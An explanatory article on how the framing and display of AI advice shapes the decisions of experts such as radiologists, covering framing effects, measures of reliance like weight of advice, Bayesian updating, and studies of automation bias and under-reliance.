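# How the presentation of AI advice changes expert judgement

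## What counts as a framing effect, and how is deference to AI measured?

AI advice is any output of an AI system that reaches the person making the final decision, such as a suggested diagnosis, a risk score or a recommended action. Radiologists, cardiologists, judges and analysts increasingly work with such advice. The same output can be presented as a label or a paragraph of reasons, before or after the expert has studied the case, and with or without a percentage. Research on the presentation of AI advice examines whether these choices change experts' decisions and whether they improve them. The field takes most of its definitions and measures from older work on the psychology of framing and on how people use advice.

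*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed X-rays with correct advice. Some saw the advice alone, and others saw it with visual annotations on the image. The researchers also varied whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a human radiologist. Physicians who received annotated advice labelled as AI made the most accurate diagnoses. Training also mattered, as physicians who were not experts in the task gained considerably from the annotated AI advice.

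The diagnosis was the same with and without the annotations, but accuracy differed. This difference is not necessarily a framing effect, because the annotations also gave physicians information about where to look on the image.

### Framing in the strict sense

A framing effect, strictly defined, is a change in decisions that results from expressing the same information in a different way. The standard example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Most students (72%) chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the same outcomes counted in deaths. Under Program C, 400 people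 would die. Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. In this group, 78% chose D.

A and C are the same program, and so are B and D. Describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved cut support for the certain option from 72% to 22%. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. They mentioned the same reversal in university faculty and physicians, but gave no figures for those groups.

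In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) presented statistics on surgery and radiation for lung cancer to 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other chronic conditions. Surgery gave the better chance of being alive after five years (34 in 100, against 22 for radiation), but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, and none died during radiation treatment. One version gave the number of patients still living at each stage, and the other gave the number dead. According to Hollingworth and Barker, in *New frontiers*, 84% of physicians chose surgery when they read that 90 of 100 patients live through the post-operative period, and 50% did when they read that 10 of 100 die. If the two groups of physicians were otherwise alike, at least 34 in every 100 would have chosen differently under the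 other wording.

Medical training therefore gave no protection, but the study is limited as evidence about professional decisions. McNeil and colleagues asked everyone to imagine having lung cancer themselves, so the physicians were choosing as patients. Some of the effect may also come from misreading. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects and found an even larger gap, with 81.3% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20.0% in the mortality version. The mortality version lists 10 deaths during treatment, 32 by one year and 66 by five years. These are running totals, but some readers added them up and got 108 deaths among 100 patients, and several participants complained about the arithmetic. When Macchi and Zulato gave the deaths in each period separately (10, then 22, then 34), the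 framing effect disappeared.

Research on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who judge whether a patient is likely to become violent, is a closer precedent for AI risk scores. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, surveyed 409 of these clinicians by post, with a 28% response rate. Clinicians perceived a much higher risk when they read it as a relative frequency than as a comparable probability. Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues, summarizing the result in *Communicating violence risk*, report that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". The study did not involve AI, but its participants were task experts, meaning people professionally trained in the task being tested, and the number they read had the form of a typical risk score.

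### Why strict framing looks irrational

Such answers break a rule called invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman (1986) state in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*: "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." The rule doesn't specify which preference is right, so an observer can tell that a strict framing effect is irrational without knowing whether surgery is better than radiation.

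Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, object that two logically equivalent descriptions can still carry different information, because people do not choose their words at random. In one of their experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die with either one or five black sides six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected, and listeners respond to this habit. When an experimenter asked for a "half-empty" cup, participants were more likely to hand over the one that had started full.

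If a speaker is more likely to use frame A when condition C holds than when it does not, then hearing A rather than the alternative is evidence for C. A patient who hears a treatment's mortality rate, for example, could reasonably infer that deaths are more common than usual. Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence for this argument strong for descriptions of a single proportion, such as a survival rate. They say the evidence is too sparse to judge for choices between a certain and a risky option, such as the disease problem.

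The objection is weaker for software with a fixed template. A program that prints every risk as a percentage of deaths uses the same format for healthy and dying patients, so the format gives no hint about the patient. A human colleague who chooses words case by case does give such hints, and a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, may do so too.

Strict framing can also apply to how the AI's accuracy is described. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some students that an AI was correct 80% of the time and others that it was wrong 20% of the time. The students then classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease with the AI's help. Those who read the error figure followed fewer of the AI's incorrect suggestions. The two statements are equivalent, so this meets the strict definition, though the students had no medical training.

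### Displays that add information

Most changes to an AI display give the expert new information, such as annotations, explanations, confidence scores or lists of alternative diagnoses. "Presentation effect" is a wider term than "framing effect" and covers any change in decisions caused by a change in the display, whether or not the information stays the same.

With numbers, it is easy to mistake a difference in information for a framing effect. A newsletter item for physicians, I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), reported that a treatment seems most beneficial when described by its relative reduction in mortality and least beneficial when described by absolute survival rates, and that doctors are as prone to this as patients. But these formats give different information. A drug that lowers mortality from 20% to 15% achieves a relative reduction of 25%, and so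 does a drug that lowers it from 0.4% to 0.3%. Someone who sees only the relative figure knows less, so it may be sensible for them to decide differently.

When a display adds information, a change in an expert's decisions does not prove error. An expert who gives less weight to a diagnosis after seeing "55% confident" has learned something if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 55% of answers with that score are correct. Whether the expert reacted too much or too little depends on how good the new information is.

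In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 participants to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice. Others also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs and from the specifications separately. When the two assessments visibly agreed, participants followed the advice more often. Visible disagreement did not change their decisions. The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be right. Agreement between two sources is often good evidence outside a laboratory, but here it made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. The researchers could tell that relying on agreement was a mistake only because they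 knew how often the AI was right in each kind of case.

### The judge-advisor experiment and the weight of advice

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the advice. Researchers usually measure it with a judge-advisor experiment, a design psychologists developed to study advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes its three stages: the person makes an initial prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. The difference between the first answer and the last measures the advice's influence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI and found that 20 used this kind of sequence.

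For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of cancer at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the doctor settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 20) ÷ (60 − 20) = 0.5, because the doctor has moved half the distance to the AI's estimate. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor adopts it completely. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that values can fall outside this range. For example, a doctor who reacts to the AI's 60% by dropping from 20% to 10% has a weight of −0.25. The ratio is also unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI says 60%, a doctor who moves just five points, from 58% to 63%, has a weight of 2.5. The weight is undefined if the first estimate equals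 the advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites earlier work by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a mean weight of about 0.54. The same average would result if every doctor moved slightly more than halfway toward the advice, or if the doctors adopted it outright in 54% of cases and ignored it in the rest. The average also doesn't show whether the doctors moved too far, which depends on how accurate the AI was compared with them.

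Many expert decisions are choices between categories, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", with no halfway point. For these, researchers often report the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as how often people change their initial answer to adopt the AI's advice. Researchers can also compare experts who see AI advice with experts who do not. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) did this with critical care physicians. The researchers arranged the possible treatments on a two-dimensional grid and recorded whether each physician chose a treatment the AI had mentioned, one adjacent to it, or another. Comparing these choices with those of unaided clinicians can show whether the advice moved physicians towards nearby treatments, even when they did not choose the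 exact one the AI suggested.

### Four outcomes, and why agreement is not enough

Measuring how much advice influences experts doesn't show whether the influence did any good. To find that out, researchers need to know which advice was right and include some that was wrong. Mishra and colleagues name four possible outcomes: correct adherence (following right advice), detrimental adherence (following wrong advice), corrective overriding (rejecting wrong advice) and detrimental overriding (rejecting right advice). Measures of over-reliance are based on detrimental adherence, and measures of under-reliance on detrimental overriding. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, as far as the available information allows.

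An invented example shows why the four have to be counted separately. Two experts each decide 100 cases. Each case has two possible answers, so an expert who overrules wrong advice gets the case right. The AI is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20.

| Outcome | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 76 | 64 |
| Follows wrong advice | 4 | 16 |
| Overrules right advice | 4 | 16 |
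| Overrules wrong advice | 16 | 4 |
| **Agreement with the AI** | **80%** | **80%** |
| **Correct decisions** | **92%** | **68%** |

Both experts agree with the AI in 80 cases. Expert A catches 16 of the AI's 20 errors and is more accurate than the AI alone. Expert B follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, 80%, and is less accurate than the AI. With agreement fixed at 80 cases, each additional piece of wrong advice an expert follows replaces a piece of right advice and leaves two fewer correct decisions. If an expert follows wrong advice *x* times, their accuracy is (100 − 2*x*)%, which can range from 60% to 100% at the same agreement rate.

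Agreement also overstates influence, because two competent judges will often reach the same answer independently. If a question has two possible answers, an expert who is right 85% of the time and never looks at the AI's output will still agree with an 80%-accurate AI in 71% of cases, provided their errors are independent. Both are right in 68% of cases and both are wrong in 3%.

Overall accuracy has a similar weakness. An expert who accepts all 100 recommendations gets 80 cases right but catches none of the AI's errors. An expert who follows 70 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and overrules 10 of each, also gets 80 cases right but catches half of the errors. A new display that raises accuracy may therefore have made experts more discerning, or only more likely to follow an AI that is usually right.

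The initial answer also matters for measuring over-reliance. Suppose that Expert B began with the correct answer in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI was wrong, and abandoned it in 10 of them. In the other six, Expert B had already made the same mistake as the AI, so the advice changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers treat such cases differently. Under what they call the traditional view, all 16 final errors count as over-reliance, a rate of 80%. A newer approach, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, includes only cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong, which gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. Each approach appeared in 10 of the 22 studies, so two published rates of over-reliance may not measure the same thing.

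The X-ray experiment with annotated advice has a related limit, because it tested only correct advice. It can show that annotations helped physicians benefit from correct advice, but not whether the annotations would have made wrong advice harder to reject.

### Trust and reliance

Questionnaires about trust are cheaper than any of these experiments, but they measure a person's attitude towards a system rather than reliance, which is what the person does with its advice. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, for example, used short written cases to test how the type of clinical decision and the amount of information about an AI tool affected physicians' ratings of their confidence in it and of its effectiveness. Such ratings can help show whether doctors would welcome a tool. They don't record whether a doctor accepted wrong advice, so they cannot be used to detect over-reliance, and Experts A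 and B in the example could give the AI the same score.

Trust and reliance can also diverge in either direction. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much, or may trust one highly because it tends to agree with them. In the second case, their trust is weak evidence of the AI's accuracy, since a system that shares their mistakes will also seem reliable to them.

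In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay users or crowd workers recruited online, and many of the tasks had nothing to do with their expertise. Published rates of over-reliance therefore come mostly from people without professional training in the task. Even with better measures, results from such participants may not apply to a radiologist reading a scan.

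## How much weight should an expert give to an AI's advice?

The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for combining an existing belief with new evidence. An expert who follows it gives AI advice more weight when the AI is accurate, and less when the AI is likely to repeat the expert's own mistakes.

### Updating on a positive result

The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

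odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a piece of AI advice is the probability of receiving that advice if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability of receiving it if the patient does not.

Suppose a doctor puts the probability of a disease at 20%, and an AI then reports that the disease is present. The AI has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of patients with the disease. Its specificity is 80%, so it clears 80% of patients without it and wrongly flags the other 20%.

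- Odds before the advice: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.90 ÷ 0.20 = 4.5
- Odds after the advice: 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.125
- Probability after the advice: 1.125 ÷ 2.125 ≈ 53%

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients like this one, 200 have the disease and the AI flags 180 of them. It also flags 160 of the 800 who are healthy. So 180 of the 340 flagged patients, or 53%, have the disease. If the AI had reported no disease, the probability would have fallen to about 3%.

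No single weight of advice is correct for every case, because how far an expert should move depends on their initial estimate. The same positive result should raise a doctor's probability estimate from 50% to 82%, but from 2% to only 8%.

The doctor's decision should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should order follow-up whenever the odds of disease exceed 0.5, a probability of about 33%. In this example, the AI's advice moves the patient's probability of disease across that threshold.

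### When the expert and the AI make the same errors

The calculation assumes that the AI raises false alarms no more often for healthy patients this doctor finds suspicious than for other healthy patients. This is often untrue. If a harmless shadow on an X-ray led to the doctor's 20% estimate, the same shadow may have triggered the AI's alarm.

The correct likelihood ratio compares patients with and without the disease whose scans look the same to the doctor. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) judge radiologists against this form of Bayes' rule. The table applies it to 1,000 patients, each of whom the doctor gives a 20% chance of having the disease. The AI's overall specificity can be 80% in every row, because it may raise fewer false alarms on scans that look clean to the doctor.

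| Overlap in errors | Flagged, with disease | Flagged, without disease | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Partial | 180 of 200 | 360 of 800 | 2 | 33% |
| So large that the AI adds nothing | 180 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 1 | 20% |

Overlap between the information the expert and the AI use can even reverse the direction in which the expert should update. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist studies an X-ray and estimates a 60% chance that the patient has it, and the AI reports 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition, since it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 85%. But if the AI normally gives much higher figures for X-rays that look this alarming, the radiologist should lower the estimate.

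*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the AI's capability and how much its evidence overlaps with the worker's determine whether the worker and the AI complement each other, the advice makes the worker's decisions worse, or the AI should decide alone.

### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists. Most worked through teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals, and the others were staff at a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The radiologists diagnosed past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system, drawn from a pool of 324.

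The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray to give a probability for each possible finding. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and studied its output for 50 example patients.

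The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read different patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. With the repeated readings, the researchers could compare a radiologist's answers about the same patient with and without advice.

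For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with a panel, which could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers built the reference answers in several other ways.

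The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, it scored 0.85. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own report scored 0.88, so each contained information that the other lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. But it did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%.

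The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. Advice improved the radiologists' answers when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and worsened them when the AI's probability was in the middle range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and harmed those who were already confident that a finding was absent. Someone who applied Bayes' rule with correct beliefs would not do worse on average after receiving more information, since they could ignore useless advice. The losses therefore suggest that the radiologists made mistakes when combining the AI's predictions with their own readings.

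### Two mistakes in combining the evidence

To identify these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

odds with the AI = (AI's likelihood ratio)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = 1 and *d* = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that allows for overlap with their own reading. The best-fitting model had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own, a mistake the researchers call automation neglect. The model also fitted best with a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction and their own reading were independent, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

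With these average weights, a doctor in the earlier example who starts at 20% and receives the positive result would have odds of about 4.5^0.26 × 0.25^0.88 ≈ 0.44, or a probability of 30%. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, this is much too low, because the correct answer is 53%. With partial overlap, it is close to the correct 33%. If the AI adds nothing, it is too high, because the doctor should have stayed at 20%.

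Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain why its advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts in the right direction but not far enough gains less than they could, but any decision they change is one that Bayes' rule would also have changed. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and their own is more dangerous, because it can make a radiologist adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

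The data match this prediction. In 25.1% of assessments, an expert who treated the AI as independent would have moved their answer in the right direction and no further than they should have. Advice brought these answers 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel's verdict on average. In another 52.4%, the expert would have moved in the right direction but too far, and answers ended up 3.2 points further away. In the remaining 22.5%, the expert would have moved in the wrong direction, and answers ended up 4.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost cancel out.

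Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of liability made radiologists willing to raise a probability estimate but not to lower it. This does not fit the results, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The averages hide differences between radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with the AI.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect.

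### Dividing cases between the expert and the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, showing them every prediction may not be the best use of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's advice. They assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

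For airspace opacity, a clouding of the lungs on an X-ray, the best policy left almost all cases to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. When misses were costly enough, it involved radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. If radiologists followed Bayes' rule, the best policy would leave 21% of cases to the AI alone even if each miss cost $10,000, but radiologists would use the AI's advice in all the others.

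The calculation treats one finding at a time and uses an older AI that reads only images, so the exact shares may not apply to current systems. It also assumes that radiologists would not change how they work once they knew which cases the AI had kept.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's researchers, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation between the roles of AI and humans, in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* that this division would change once AI systems could handle the range of tasks that a senior medical resident does.

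In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested such a division of work with members of the public as fact-checkers. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true while seeing a calibrated probability from the language model GPT-4o. When the AI put a statement's chance of being true below 33% or above 69%, participants were less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI was uncertain, they improved on it. At an AI probability of 50%, no better than a coin toss, participants were right 62% of the time.

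The researchers used these results to design several policies and tested them on new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People decide every case, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
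| The AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

The AI's advice helped when people had to decide every case. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to people, showing them its probability for those remaining cases made no significant difference.

The participants' main mistake also differed from the radiologists'. The participants responded to the AI's probability about as strongly as they should have, but were overconfident in their own information. For example, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. A system designed for people who overrate themselves may need to give them feedback on their own record more than reassurance about the AI. It is unclear whether the two groups differed because of the task, the participants' lack of training or the different statistical methods.

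The method behind these policies assumes that advice affects accuracy only through the probability it conveys, not through its wording. The researchers presented all advice as probabilities to avoid framing effects, so their results do not show how people would respond to the same advice in another form.

### Relying the wrong amount and relying in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in research on reliance. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, yet many of the errors in these experiments come from people accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as over-reliance.

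Their measure of reliance covers only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's, and is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's results with three scores:

- **Baseline:** the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- **Benchmark:** the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses the answer more likely to be right.
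- **Constrained benchmark:** the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the person did, but picks the best cases in which to do so.

The gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the constrained benchmark and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

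Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 scans, and one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 90% of the 60 sharp scans and 40% of the 40 blurred ones. Always following the AI gives 54 + 16 = 70 correct answers. Following it on the sharp scans and overruling it on the blurred ones gives 54 + 24 = 78, so the appropriate level of reliance is to follow the AI in 60% of these disagreements.

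Now suppose the radiologist follows the AI on 50 sharp scans and 30 blurred ones, and cannot tell good advice from bad in any other way. At this reliance level of 80%, the radiologist would get 64 answers right on average. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 80 times would do so on all 60 sharp scans and 20 blurred ones, and get 74 right. The radiologist loses 4 correct answers by following the AI too often and 10 by following it on the wrong scans.

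Reaching the right level of reliance would not be enough. A colleague who followed the AI on 60 scans picked at random would have no reliance loss, but would get only 54 right, 16 fewer than if they always followed it.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to data from earlier experiments with online participants. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little, and most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions.

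In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Some saw the AI's answer with a heat map of the words that influenced it, and others saw the answer with a figure for the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar in both groups, but discrimination loss was smaller in the group that saw the accuracy figure.

The exact size of these losses is uncertain. Almost every case in the data was unique, and the main estimates of the ideal score were upper bounds, which can exaggerate how much people could have gained. The researchers reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method that grouped similar cases. Because the participants were not experts, the results do not show whether experts such as radiologists and judges lose more from how much they rely on AI advice or from when they rely on it.

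### Why more deference helps with one AI and harms with another

An expert should defer more to a more accurate AI. In the first example, the positive result raised the doctor's estimate from 20% to 53%. If the AI had wrongly flagged only 5% of healthy patients, its likelihood ratio would have been 18 and the estimate should have risen to 82%. If it had wrongly flagged 60%, the ratio would have been 1.5 and the estimate should have risen only to 27%.

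A simple formula shows what this means for the design of a display. Suppose an expert follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, and is no more likely to do so when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Then:

accuracy with advice = expert's accuracy + share followed × (AI's accuracy − expert's accuracy)

Whether a more persuasive display improves an expert's accuracy depends on whether the AI is more accurate than the expert. Suppose an expert is right 85% of the time, and a more persuasive display raises the share of AI advice the expert follows from 40% to 60%. The expert's accuracy rises from 89% to 91% if the AI is right 95% of the time, but falls from 79% to 76% if the AI is right 70% of the time. A display that helps the expert tell good advice from bad could improve accuracy with either AI.

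In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was consistently better than the participants, and Guo and colleagues found that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the participants' answers. In such a setting, a display can appear successful just by making people follow the AI more often.

The best arrangement also changes as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o in their fact-checking system with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. A display that encouraged people to doubt the older model, when they had good reason to, could therefore lead them to rely too little on the newer one.

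## Do experts defer too much or too little?

Experts sometimes defer too much to AI advice and sometimes too little. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In other experiments, radiologists have got most cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The difference comes partly from the experts and partly from researchers' choices about which kinds of error to test and how often to make the AI wrong.

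### Following wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading findings on breast images. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

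| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, still got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias in these cases, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

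These figures compare readings made after right suggestions with readings made after wrong ones, not with unaided readings, so they combine the gain from right suggestions and the loss from wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

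In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI and once without. The AI marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. On ten of the scans, the AI had produced at least one false alarm in routine use. When reading with the AI, the radiologists looked at its marks before the original images. They rated each stretch of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present).

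The three least experienced radiologists rated the places with false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 when they could see its marks. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI, up from 9 without it. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 certainly normal ratings to 14, a change small enough to be due to chance. The three most experienced, all certified neuroradiologists, gave 19 such ratings both times. Three people are too few to show that neuroradiologists generally resist false alarms, but the pattern matches the one in mammography.

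The AI also helped the least experienced group, who found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although this change was not statistically significant. Their readiness to accept the AI's marks probably caused both the gain and the extra false alarms. All three groups read faster with the AI, by 24% on average.

An AI can also mislead by failing to mark a cancer. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 false alarms. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used the AI, and their eyes came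 to rest on the images slightly less often.

When the AI raised false alarms, however, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39% of these cases compared with 21% without it. All ten readers worked without the AI first, so the order may explain part of both this improvement and the drop on cancers the AI missed. Even so, the drop is large for such experienced readers. Experience may protect experts less when the AI fails to mark a cancer than when it marks something wrongly, because they can inspect a wrong mark and dismiss it.

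### Rejecting right advice

In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found under-reliance outside medicine. They compared laypeople with professionals who make forecasts regularly. NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg, identifies these professionals as working in national security. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than the laypeople did, which made them less accurate. Someone who knows a subject well should often rely less on advice than a beginner would, but the loss of accuracy shows that these professionals relied on it too little.

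*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first round, the radiologists recorded a diagnosis for each of 75 patients, saw the AI's diagnosis, and made a final decision. At least 30 days later, they read 100 scans, half of them new. The researchers checked the diagnoses against biopsy results.

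| Accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, 75 scans | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second round, 100 scans | not measured | 69.6% | 76.0% |

In the first round, the average radiologist disagreed with the AI about 23 scans and changed their diagnosis on fewer than five of them. When radiologists overruled the AI, they were right 44.4% of the time. Each scan had only two possible answers, so the AI was right the other 55.6% of the time. Over 18 such scans, the average radiologist would have made about two more correct diagnoses by accepting the AI's answer. This difference could be due to chance in the first round, but it was statistically significant in the second.

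Before the second round, each radiologist saw their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with the AI's help, and had to answer a question about these figures. The AI's diagnosis now also appeared at the start of each case. Agreement with the AI rose slightly, from 75.5% to 78.4%. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, however, the radiologists' accuracy went from 65.7% to 64.7%, still below the AI's 70.0%. When radiologists overruled the AI in the second round, they were right only 35.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues made both changes at once, so they cannot separate the effect of the feedback from that of seeing the AI's answer first.

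The radiologists still contributed something the AI lacked. In the first round, a majority vote among the eight of them, each using the AI, was right on 73.3% of scans, significantly better than the AI alone. The vote did not beat the AI in the second round.

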